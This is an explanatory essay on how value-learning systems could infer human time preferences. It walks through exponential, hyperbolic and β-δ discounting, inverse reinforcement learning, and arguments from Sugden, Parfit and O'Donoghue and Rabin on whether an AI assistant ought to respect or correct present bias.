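# Inferring human time preferences in value learning and whether to correct present bias

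## Discounting, present bias and learning preferences from behaviour

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that work out what people want, mostly from what they do, and act on it. People usually give a benefit less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Economists call this discounting and have argued about its causes since the 1830s. Anyone who builds a system that learns from human choices has to make some assumption about discounting, even if only by accepting a default.

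An AI assistant that sees a person buy a gym membership and then stay at home has conflicting evidence about whether they want to exercise. To help, it has to determine whether the person's impatience is part of what they want or an error. If it is part of what they want, the assistant should leave them alone and perhaps help them cancel the membership, but if it is an error, the assistant should do something to get them to the gym.

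People sometimes regard their own impatience as a mistake and sometimes do not. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still misrepresent what the person values. But Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reviewed the experimental work on choices over time and concluded that people who depart from the standard economic model generally do not regard their departures as errors. Both observations can be true, of different people or of one person's different habits, which is a large part of why it is difficult to decide whether to correct present bias.

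### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight a person gives now to a benefit that arrives after a delay t. By convention d(0) = 1. If d is 0.9 for a delay of one year, a benefit worth 10 next year counts as 9 today. Three forms matter here:

- Exponential discounting: d(t) = γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Every further period of waiting cuts the weight by the same proportion. With γ = 0.9 the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73.
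- Hyperbolic discounting: d(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The first period of waiting halves the weight, while the tenth takes off only about 9 percent of what remains.
- Quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting: weight 1 for now, and βδ^t for any later time. The factor β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that is not immediate, and δ then does the same job as γ.

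The β-δ form simplifies the hyperbolic one, and is useful because it separates two things people lump together as impatience. The parameter δ measures long-run patience, while β measures present bias, the extra weight on the immediate present that makes people reverse earlier plans.

Exponential discounting became standard in economics after Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937, although he called the assumption arbitrary and denied that his formula had any link to welfare. It is also standard in reinforcement learning, which trains software agents to collect reward. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), the discount factor (γ) in reinforcement learning not only describes patience but also stands in for uncertainty about when a task will end, and makes training more stable by reducing noise from distant rewards. An engineer may therefore have chosen γ for convenience, which makes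 it a poor guide to how a person values future rewards.

The exponential form describes people badly. Frederick and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in which Richard Thaler asked how much money people would need later to be as content as with $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These answers imply average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay. Frederick and colleagues also compared estimates across many studies and found that discount rates again fell as delays grew longer. But the decline disappeared when they excluded studies with delays of a year or less. Steep discounting therefore seems mostly limited to the near future, which is roughly what the β-δ form assumes.

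### Preference reversal

When discount rates decline with delay, a person's choice between two rewards can change if both are postponed equally. Someone offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow may well take the $100. The same person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, even though both choices offer an extra $10 for waiting one more day.

Evans and colleagues use this example with the discount function 1/(1+t), where t is in days. This is far steeper than anything in Thaler's answers, but it keeps the arithmetic short. $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55 today, less than $100 now. For the later pair, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the $100 is nine days away, both options are worth 10, and after that the $100 is worth more. On day 30 the person abandons the plan and takes the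 $100, although they have learned nothing new and neither sum has changed.

The β-δ form produces the same reversal more crudely, by applying one extra factor, β, to all future rewards. Let β = 0.8 and δ = 1. Then $110 tomorrow is valued at $88, so the person prefers $100 now. If both payments are moved a month ahead, β applies to both, and the person prefers the $110, valued at $88, to the $100, valued at $80.

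An exponential discounter never does this. Moving both payments 30 days into the future multiplies both values by γ^30, so their order doesn't change. The economist Robert Strotz recognised in the 1950s that under every other discount function, the passage of time alone can reverse a person's preferences and upset their plans.

The evidence for preference reversals has a gap. In the experiments that Frederick and colleagues cite, subjects preferred $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and they stated both preferences at the same time. Researchers usually infer that these subjects would switch to the $100 if they were asked again a month later. That inference assumes that a person's discount function stays the same from one date to the next. The assumption is plausible, and the gym members who stay at home are some reason to believe it, but the subjects' answers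 alone don't establish it.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

The main technical framework for learning preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. A reward function assigns a number to each act or outcome according to how much a person wants it. A policy specifies what the person does in each situation, or how likely they are to do each thing. IRL looks for a reward function that would explain an observed policy, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the aim is to find a policy that earns a lot of reward.

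Economists have a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both methods and describe their common aim as inferring preferences from choices on the assumption that people are rational. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

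To infer rewards from behaviour, a researcher has to assume a procedure by which people turn rewards into actions, here called the planner. The usual planner adds up discounted reward over the whole future and mostly picks the best action, with some random slips. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(αQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after choosing a, and α measures how reliably they choose well. Other things equal, a slip is as likely to favour next year as tonight, so the model cannot represent a systematic pull towards the present. Rawat and Rust note that work in this field often treats the discount factor in Q as known in advance, which means assuming how patient the person is instead of inferring it from their choices.

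The same behaviour can fit several combinations of reward function and planner. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* and argue that the usual planner looks much too far ahead. They replaced it with one whose foresight is limited and varies with the situation, then tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On episodes held out from training, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 55 to 65 percent in the crossing task and from 63 to 72 percent in the driving task. This is decent evidence that a more human-like planner describes people better, but predictive accuracy can't show whether those people would have wanted to look further ahead.

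The choice of planner can also reverse the conclusion about what someone likes. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. An algorithm with the standard planner infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. When the researchers allowed for hyperbolic discounting, their algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café and gives in to temptation when the doughnuts are close by. That probability is far from conclusive, and it depends on the starting assumptions about how noisy the agent's choices are.

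Present bias is only one way people fall short of the standard planner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they enjoy. The user's early choices are experiments, so a system that treats them as settled taste will misjudge the user's preferences.

### Ratings and comparisons

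Much current preference learning asks people to judge outputs rather than observing how they live. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the predominant method for aligning large language models. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward function r so that the probability of choosing response A over response B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. They then train the model to produce responses with high reward.

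The question about impatience also arises, in a different form, when a reward is fitted to comparisons. Late at night, a student might pick a finished solution to a homework problem over a set of hints that would teach the method, and the fitted reward for finished solutions would go up. The same student might well choose the hints if asked at the start of term what sort of help they would like over the coming months. Both answers are sincere, but the formula has no term for the difference between them. Rawat makes the general point that optimising for preferences is not an analysis of welfare unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, roughly a defensible account of how the choices arose from what the person values. Comparisons are still behaviour, so inferring values from them still requires assuming a planner.

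### The gym example in full

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) works through a small example about a gym membership. A person can buy a membership or go home. If they buy it, they can then exercise or go home. If they exercise, they enjoy the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+t), so rewards are weighted by 1 now, 1/2 at the next step and 1/3 at the step after that.

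At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Going home without buying is worth 0, and buying but then going home is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise.

Once the person has bought the membership, the effort of exercising is immediate and counts in full. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is still worth 0, so the person no longer wants to carry out the plan.

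Skalse and Abate define three types of agent, which differ in how they deal with their own inconsistency. A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, so it buys the membership expecting to exercise and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and waste the money, so it never buys. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises even though exercising has become unattractive.

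| Agent | What it does | Value of this course, judged at the start | Value of the last step, judged after buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | −1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 | Does not arise |
| Resolute | Buys, then exercises | 1 | −1 |

All three agents have the same reward function and the same discount function. The resolute agent does best and the naive agent worst when judged from the start, but when judged from after the purchase, the naive agent makes the right choice and the resolute agent makes a mistake. The dispute over correcting present bias is largely about which of these two evaluations should take priority, and calculation can't settle that. The question would not arise under exponential discounting because all three agents would act alike.

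Suppose an observer assumes that these agents discount exponentially. With the rewards above, an exponential discounter buys the membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and does neither if γ is lower, so no value of γ explains buying and then going home. The naive agent does exactly that, so the observer must either treat the purchase as a mistake or infer different rewards, for instance that the person likes owning a membership. An assistant that acted on the second conclusion would renew the membership every year.

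The sophisticated agent's preferences are even harder to infer. Someone who never buys a membership looks exactly like someone with no interest in exercise, and even unlimited data may not separate these explanations. A different offer could distinguish them. Suppose the gym charges members a penalty of 2 for not turning up. After buying, going home is worth −2 and exercising −1, so the sophisticated agent would exercise. It foresees this and signs up at the start for a plan worth 1. A person with no wish to exercise would have no reason to choose a contract with a penalty over staying at home.

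Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device, and they treat demand for one as a sign of sophistication. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch with executive students at MIT who had to write three short papers. One group could set its own deadlines, with a penalty for each day late. They could have made everything due at the end of the semester, but many chose earlier dates. Few spaced the dates evenly, though, and those who didn't got worse results. The students seem to have known that they would put things off, but not by how much. That fits the reviewers' impression that most people fall between naive and sophisticated, although they add that behavioural evidence for this was quite limited.

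The gym example still produces a reversal in β-δ form, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On the day of purchase, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 15 = 6, but after the purchase exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. If the person considers the whole plan a month ahead, no part of it is immediate, so β halves every term and the plan comes out well ahead of staying at home. The long-run self is the person making this kind of choice, where all the dates lie in the future. People who want AI systems to correct for present bias usually mean that the systems should serve the long-run self. In the model, the long-run self is only the same person asked earlier, though the phrase can make it sound like the real person.

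### One's own future and other people's

In the gym example, the same person bears the burden, gets the benefit, and will later be glad or sorry about the decision. Many decisions about the future benefit some people and burden others. If a town pumps its groundwater faster than rain replaces it, current residents enjoy cheap water, but the residents who find the wells dry in a hundred years have no say in the decision.

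The town's current residents may give little weight to those later residents because they doubt that the wells will run dry, or because they expect their descendants to be rich enough to bring water in from elsewhere. Both are reasons to discount a future harm, but neither is about when it happens. Pure time preference, which is separate from such reasons, means caring less about welfare only because it comes later. Between generations, that means caring less about people because they live later.

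The two kinds of impatience are easy to confuse, partly because the same mathematics describes both. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the β-δ formula in 1968 to study altruism between generations. Jon Elster, and then David Laibson, later applied it to one person's choices over time. John Rae had already distinguished the two in 1834, in the first detailed account of why some societies save more than others. He listed concern for others, which leads people to leave bequests, separately from the capacity for self-restraint.

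Present bias is separate from how much a person cares about later generations. Someone may never use their gym membership and still save money for grandchildren they have not met. Someone else may keep every plan they make, with β equal to 1, and care nothing about what happens after their own death. Correcting present bias would get the first person to the gym, but the second person has none to correct. If anything is wrong with the second person's attitude to later generations, it must be something other than present bias.

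The boundary between imprudence and neglect of others is open to challenge. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's connection to their own distant future weakens with time, so that their self in forty years is somewhat like another person. If Parfit was right, long-term imprudence resembles a mild case of neglecting others. The two still differ in practice for a learning system, because a person's later self will eventually act and may leave a record of regret or satisfaction, while people who do not yet exist provide no choices or ratings to learn from. They can enter the system's objective only if living people care about them or the designers give them standing, meaning that their interests count in their own right.

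### Four views

There are four main positions on how a system should treat all this, and they are partly answers to different questions.

- Respect impatience: how a person trades sooner against later is part of what they want, and a system that serves them should take it as it finds it.
- Correct it: present bias is a fault in the planner, so the system should infer what the long-run self wants and serve that.
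- Let the person's own reflection decide: impatience counts when the person would endorse it after information, experience or thought, and a system should look for that endorsement before it either indulges the impatience or overrides it.
- Count future people whatever the living prefer: those who will live later have standing of their own, so their welfare belongs in the objective even if nobody alive today gives it any weight.

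## The case for respecting people's impatience

A person deciding how much of next year's health to give up for a free evening tonight will live through both, so the decision seems to be theirs. An assistant that books a workout after they choose the free evening takes that decision away from them. John Stuart Mill stated the underlying principle in 1859: power may be used over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good.

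The economist Robert Sugden, in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, describes paternalism as treating an adult as a guardian treats a child, usually uninvited. It need not involve force. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call their own programme paternalistic, although it "nudges" people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. An AI assistant will often have this milder influence, through what it suggests and leaves out. Mill's principle applies less strongly to an assistant that the user can ignore than to one that controls the user's calendar and bank account.

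In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) distinguishes two reasons for deferring to people about their own interests. The first is that what is good for a person may depend on their own attitudes, or that those attitudes are the best evidence of it. The second is respect for their autonomy, which can require deference even from someone who thinks the person is mistaken. Autonomy is the safer justification for a designer, because it doesn't require showing that skipping the gym is good for the person who skips it.

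### Is it irrational to want things sooner?

The case for deference would be stronger still if impatience were not a mistake. Philosophers use the term near bias for preferring good things sooner and bad things later purely because of when they happen. This excludes discounting for risk, which is generally not considered irrational. The term includes both present bias and steady exponential discounting of one's own welfare.

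In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man called Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude. He often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it worse.

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it unreasonable to care more about an experience just because it comes earlier or later. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025), a survey of the dispute, sets out the modern form of this view. The argument is that rational preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning those that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. How soon a pleasure will come is such a difference, so near bias is irrational.

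Defenders can reject either premise. David Hume held that reason cannot condemn a basic preference, even one for what you admit is your lesser good. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue more moderately that some grounds for a preference count neither for nor against it, and that a rational person may act on them. Someone who thinks a person's good consists in getting what they want can go further and argue that if Proximus wants his pleasures sooner, having them sooner is in one way better for him.

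Podgorski describes a man called Garfield who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, merely because he hates having pain on Mondays. Most people think that Garfield is irrational, but the replies that protect Proximus seem to protect him too. Hume's support for impatience is also qualified. He described resolving a year ahead to choose the greater good and then giving way as the moment approached, and he called this an infirmity that he might very much regret. Parfit simply stipulated that Proximus has no regrets, so defending Proximus does not settle what to do for people who dislike their own impatience.

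Parfit showed how hard it is for someone who believes in self-interest to criticise Proximus. The obvious criticism is that a pain does not hurt less because it comes later. Parfit thought this an excellent argument, but a pain does not hurt less because it is someone else's, either. Anyone who uses the argument against near bias therefore seems to need another reason for caring more about their own pain than a stranger's. Parfit also described a patient who wakes in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. Most people in his place would hope to have had the ten hours yesterday. If that preference is rational, timing sometimes matters, and the critic has to explain why it matters whether a pain is past or future but not whether a future pain is near or far.

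Parfit also defended a present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on the aims one has now rather than those one will have later. This theory gives impatience limited support, because it permits near bias only in people who, at the time, really care more about what comes soon. Podgorski observes that it does not permit someone whose present aim is a pleasant life as a whole to discount later pleasures.

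Other defenders say that people can reasonably care less about their distant selves because they have less in common with them psychologically. Podgorski responds with the example of Jekyll, a patient who must have a painful operation and take a pill that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. On this theory, he might reasonably choose the two hours, because he will have little in common with the person who suffers them. Podgorski thinks it fairly clear that he should not. The example is persuasive, at least where the benefit at stake is avoiding pain.

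### Constant rates and changing rates

Many economists take a middle position, allowing people to discount the future at any rate as long as it is constant, because only a constant rate keeps their plans consistent over time. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, argues that this position has little to support it. If different people may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person must always use the same rate. Greene was replying to the philosopher Craig Callender, who thinks that non-exponential discounting is rationally permissible. Greene agrees that it is permissible if any discounting of welfare is, but thinks that no discounting of welfare is permissible. On this account, the real disagreement is over whether anyone can criticise a preference for its content, and not only for its consistency.

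This matters for value learning because the usual proposal for correcting present bias is a version of the middle position. A system that sets β to 1 but leaves the person's δ alone treats one part of their impatience as an error and the other as a preference. Its designer needs to explain why the two parts should be treated differently.

The best-known account is that inconsistent people can lose money and gain nothing. In Podgorski's example, a person on Monday discounts Tuesday's pleasure by 50 percent relative to Monday's, and Wednesday's by a further 33 percent relative to Tuesday's. On Monday they will pay a small fee to swap six units of pleasure on Tuesday for ten on Wednesday, since ten units less 33 percent is still more than six. On Tuesday, they discount Wednesday's ten units by 50 percent, which leaves only five, so they pay a second fee to reverse the swap and end up with the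 six units they started with.

Defenders reply that the person loses only if they discount in the same way on both days, and that changing one's preferences is not generally irrational. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that no other set of preferences would serve the person better in every situation, judged from each of the person's own points of view. Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden suggest that such losses show irrationality only if the person could have controlled both trades at a single moment, which they never could here.

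Levi and Hedden's answer works less well once an assistant is involved. An assistant that takes the order on Monday and can predict the order on Tuesday can foresee both fees. If it carries out both orders without comment, it serves its user badly by any standard the user holds on either day.

### Whose standard makes it a bias?

Calling a choice biased implies that there is a correct choice to compare it with. When an optical illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, we can measure them with a ruler. Sugden points out that many supposed biases can't be checked against a standard in this way, and a preference for staying at home tonight over being fitter in the spring is plausibly one of them.

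Thaler and Sunstein describe a traveller at Chicago's O'Hare Airport who heads for a stall selling fruit and yoghurt, smells cinnamon buns and buys one instead. They regard the bun as a lapse from a good plan. In Sugden's parallel example, he hears on a Friday that Saturday will be fine, and decides to clean the patio and weed the garden. On Saturday he feels the sun, drops the plan and goes to the seaside for crab sandwiches. The café still has some because its owner read the same forecast and bought extra crab for people who would come on impulse.

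In both stories, someone abandons a plan on impulse, and a business profits from foreseeing the impulse. Few people would say that the café owner exploited a weakness. If the bun seems different, it may be because observers disapprove of buns and approve of days by the sea. A designer who writes "temptation" into a model of the user may likewise be expressing disapproval. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds the practical worry that any list of biases built into such a model depends on current knowledge of human psychology and may omit important ones. The list may also include some that are not errors.

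This argument doesn't cover errors that people acknowledge as their own. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts that a regulator can correct such errors. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they could reasonably welcome a rule that makes the important clauses prominent. Sugden objects to fuel-economy rules justified by the claim that car buyers neglect running costs, because buyers may not believe that they do. By this test, an assistant may help a smoker who wants to quit, but Proximus has no acknowledged error for it to correct.

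### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Sugden's fullest answer is to stop looking for a person's true preferences, partly because he doubts that a consistent set of preferences underlies inconsistent choices. He instead judges economic arrangements by what they allow people to choose, an approach he first set out in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004). In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he states the criterion as each individual's opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. These preferences need not be consistent from one occasion to the next.

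Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can tell that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at 75 you will want a world cruise or money for a dogs' home, and your adviser doesn't need to know either. The criterion also relies on an idea of the self in which people regard their future preferences as their own, even if they can't predict them or would now like them to be different, and so regard future opportunities as opportunities for themselves.

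A small model illustrates this. Identical consumers live through two periods. Each consumer starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else they might consume. In the first period they want to spend three times as much on other things as on wine, and they expect to feel the same later. In the second period they want the opposite. If no one foresees this change, wine costs a third of a unit of money in the first period and three units in the second, and everyone consumes half a unit of each good in each period. If traders foresee it, they buy wine early and sell it later, and competition between them keeps the price at one unit of money in both periods. Consumers then drink a quarter of a unit of wine in the first period and three quarters in the second, so in each period they get what they want at that time and are willing to pay for.

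Sugden regards the traders as providing an extra opportunity, and in the second period the consumers would agree. Their second-period utility function gives the outcome a score of −0.56 with traders and −0.69 without. But their first-period function, applied to what they actually consume over both periods, gives −0.84 with traders and −0.69 without, so their earlier selves would have preferred the traders to stay away. The model concerns a change in taste rather than impatience, but the same thing happens whenever a market lets people act on an impulse that upsets a plan.

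The criterion also leaves many questions unanswered because, as Thoma notes, it ranks only sets of options, and only when one set contains everything in the other. That may be enough for judging whether markets should be open, but it is little help to an assistant deciding whether to renew a membership.

### What a respecting system would do

An assistant that acts for people needs a more definite procedure. A system that respected impatience could work as follows:

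1. Observe choices with different delays, including some where one reward is immediate and some where every reward lies in the future.
2. Choose a family of discount functions, such as the hyperbolic or β-δ form, and assume that the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute about their own reversals.
3. Fit the reward function and the discount function together, so that the observed choices come out as probable as possible.
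4. When acting for the person, weight the fitted rewards by the fitted discount function and take the option with the highest total.

Suppose that someone's choices show them to be indifferent between $50 today and $75 in 30 days. With the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1+kt), and t in days, k is 1/60, though this estimate would also reflect any doubts the person had about being paid. A shop then offers the person a refund of $60 today or $100 in 60 days. The later sum is worth 100/2 = $50 to them now, so an assistant that respects their impatience takes the $60. A system designed to correct present bias could infer the person's discount function in the same way, but it would replace that function with another before choosing between the refunds.

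Sugden's criterion suggests a different kind of assistant, one that behaves like the café owner. It would predict what its user will want on Saturday and make sure both the beach and the garden tools were available. It would need good predictions, but not a theory of what the user really values.

### When preferences reverse

A person whose preferences reverse has no single ranking for the system to respect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change or conflict across contexts. The weighting in step 4 depends on the date from which the system measures delays, and the person's choices do not determine which date it should use. Skalse and Abate's gym example shows how much depends on that date.

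An assistant that always served the person's current preference would act like the naive agent, buying the membership and later cancelling the workout, so the person would pay for nothing. A defender could reply, following Sugden, that both decisions were the person's own. If the assistant instead foresaw the cancellation and didn't buy, as the sophisticated agent does, it would abandon the plan the person liked best at the outset.

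If the assistant instead holds to the first plan, like the resolute agent, it refuses to cancel the workout. This overrides what the person wants at the time, so it looks like the paternalism that the view set out to avoid, except that it enforces the wishes of the person's earlier self. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that when commitment devices use up resources, making a resolution and keeping it can benefit both the earlier and the later self. But in the gym example the later self does not benefit, since it judges that going home would be better. A better defence is that people can authorise this treatment in advance, which makes it less objectionable than paternalism they never agreed to.

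Offering people a way to commit themselves makes that authorisation explicit. The assistant could find a gym that charges a penalty for not turning up, large enough to make the person go, and let them decide whether to join. But if another firm sells a waiver of the penalty for 0.5, the person, once they have joined, would rather buy the waiver and stay at home than exercise, and an assistant that served only their current preference would find it for them. Sugden recognises that competitive markets supply ways out of commitments as well as commitments, so binding oneself may work only if the law forbids some voluntary transactions. Sugden's formal theory gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's own later choices, but Sugden concedes that the criterion may need amending for people who want them. Elsewhere, Sugden admits to having perhaps been too casual in doubting that people often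 recognise their own self-control problems.

Thoma defends a more cautious response developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Leaving aside choices that rest on clear mistakes of fact, they count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When choices reverse and neither rests on such a mistake, Bernheim and Rangel treat it as indeterminate which option is better. That is an honest answer, and an assistant could respond by asking the user instead of guessing. But the approach gives no guidance in the cases where present bias matters.

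People who defend respecting impatience would probably most favour a system that follows a person's current wishes but offers ways to commit to later choices, because the person decides whether to be bound. The designer still has to decide when to offer a commitment and how easy it should be to escape. Both decisions favour one of the person's selves, present or future, over another, so the designer cannot avoid the kind of value judgement that these defenders criticise in those who would correct people's impatience.

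### What the living owe to descendants

The view gives later generations weight only to the extent that living people show they care about them. If someone gives up holidays to save for their grandchildren, the fitted reward function will include the grandchildren's welfare, and the assistant will protect the savings. If the residents of the town that is draining its groundwater show no concern for whoever lives there in a hundred years, a system serving them will help them keep pumping.

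Few everyday purchases visibly affect people a century from now, so a system that learned mainly from purchases could infer almost no concern for them, even in someone who cared a good deal. Donations, wills and votes would be better evidence of that concern.

The arguments for respecting impatience are also weaker here. Mill's principle protects choices that can harm only the chooser, and it expressly allows interference to prevent harm to others. Podgorski's survey of near bias covers only people's preferences about their own pleasures and pains. In Sugden's model, the people who want more wine in the second period are the people who sold it in the first, whereas the town's later residents have no part in today's decisions about the water. A defender can still say that an assistant works for its users and that protecting later residents is a job for the law, but a person's right to run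 their own life does not establish whose interests the assistant's objective should include.

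## The case for correcting present bias

Almost everyone has resolved to exercise, save money or stop smoking, then failed and regretted it. A system that treats every lapse as a preference will conclude that these people want to skip exercise, spend their money and smoke, and will help them do more of each. Observing them for longer will only make the system more confident in this wrong conclusion, because lapses show up in behaviour every day, while resolutions and regrets mostly don't. People who favour correcting present bias want the system to infer what the person was trying to do and help with that.

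In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant activity on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would be apt to put the work off. They offer this as common observation, not as an experimental result. A system that observed only the choice on 1 April would infer that people who put the work off consider a two-week delay worth an extra hour of it, although in February they would have rejected that trade.

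### The long-run criterion

To call the April choice a mistake, a designer needs a standard for what is better for the person. O'Donoghue and Rabin use what they call the long-run perspective. They imagine a period 0 when the person has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally. In β-δ terms, this means evaluating every plan with β = 1. This standard can keep any long-run impatience in δ, though their model sets δ = 1 for simplicity.

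*Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) applies this to a bag of potato chips that gives immediate pleasure v, costs p and later does harm c to the buyer's health. By the long-run standard, the person should buy it when v is greater than c + p, but in the shop they buy it when v is greater than β(c + p). The price is discounted by β along with the harm because spending money now means doing without something else later. If c + p is 5 and β is 0.8, the person buys whenever the pleasure is worth more than 4. A system that corrects present bias would correct only the purchases where the pleasure is worth between 4 and 5. Someone who values the pleasure at 7 should still buy the chips.

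Sceptics ask why a designer should treat present bias (β) as an error but steady discounting (δ) as a preference. O'Donoghue and Rabin can reply that people disown only present bias. They describe the pull of immediate gratification as something people disagree with at every other moment of their lives. For example, a shopper may want chips at the till despite not wanting them last week, and will regret buying them next week. Steady discounting doesn't create this conflict between what a person wants at different times.

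Some economists would instead call one course of action better only if the person prefers it at every date. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is too demanding, because a change that the person wants at every date but one would then not count as better.

Counting selves is less decisive than it sounds, because the selves who favor the workout from a distance don't have to do it, and it is easy to commit a future self to hard work. The person in period 0 is impartial between dates, but also doesn't feel the tiredness they will feel when the workout is due. Much of the dispute is about whether that distance makes them a better judge or a less informed one. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, accept that economists have no agreed welfare criterion, but expect the long-run criterion to be accepted eventually.

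They expect this partly because the different criteria often give the same answer. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the naive agent pays for a membership and never uses it, which is worse than staying at home by every self's judgement. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of a task that someone must do once, naive people can end up with outcomes that are worse for all their selves when the effort comes before the reward, while people who foresee their own behaviour never do. An assistant that warned the gym agent against buying the membership would not have to favour one self over another. But it would only be correcting a bad forecast, and to meet the long-run criterion the agent would have to buy the membership and go.

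A small bias can also do a lot of harm. A naive person with β just below 1 may keep putting off an unpleasant task, each time expecting to do it tomorrow, until the small losses add up to a large one. Sophisticated people avoid this procrastination but can do badly when the reward comes first. They know they will give in eventually, so they see less point in holding out and give in sooner.

Foresight can reverse the visible effect of present bias. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and the sport on television gets better each day. The paper is worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 on either other day, while the sport they miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, they write on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. With β at 0.5, a naive writer plans on Friday to write on Saturday, puts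 it off again, and writes on Sunday for a gain of 5. A sophisticated writer with the same β foresees this delay and writes on Friday for a gain of 9. An observer who ignored present bias might wrongly conclude that the Friday writer cares little about quality and that the Sunday writer doesn't much like Sunday's match. A system that corrects for present bias therefore has to estimate both how biased people are and how well they foresee their own behaviour.

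### Measuring the bias

A researcher can separate β from δ by comparing choices that involve the present with choices between future dates. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a household's credit-card borrowing depends heavily on β, while its retirement saving depends mainly on δ.

A researcher can find evidence of present bias without seeing anyone change their mind. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a man called Johnny who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, he would give a day one year from now a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, relative to today. Nobody cares 40 times as much about today as about a day next year, so Johnny can't be an exponential discounter. On this argument, any noticeable impatience from one day to the next is evidence of present bias, so the gap in the evidence for preference reversals matters less.

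However, Johnny's impatience has to concern when he enjoys things or exerts effort, not when he is paid. Someone who can save or borrow has no reason to take a smaller sum early, because they can choose separately when to spend the money. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared money with real effort and found present bias only for effort. Asking whether a user prefers $100 today or $110 tomorrow may therefore be a poor way to estimate their β.

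O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn other economists against blaming present bias for too much. They think that differences in how much people smoke owe far more to how much people like cigarettes, what cigarettes cost and whether their friends smoked than to present bias. This warning matters for designers of systems that correct present bias, because such a system may adjust β to explain behaviour that comes from an unusual taste, and then "correct" the taste.

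### Learning from a detour

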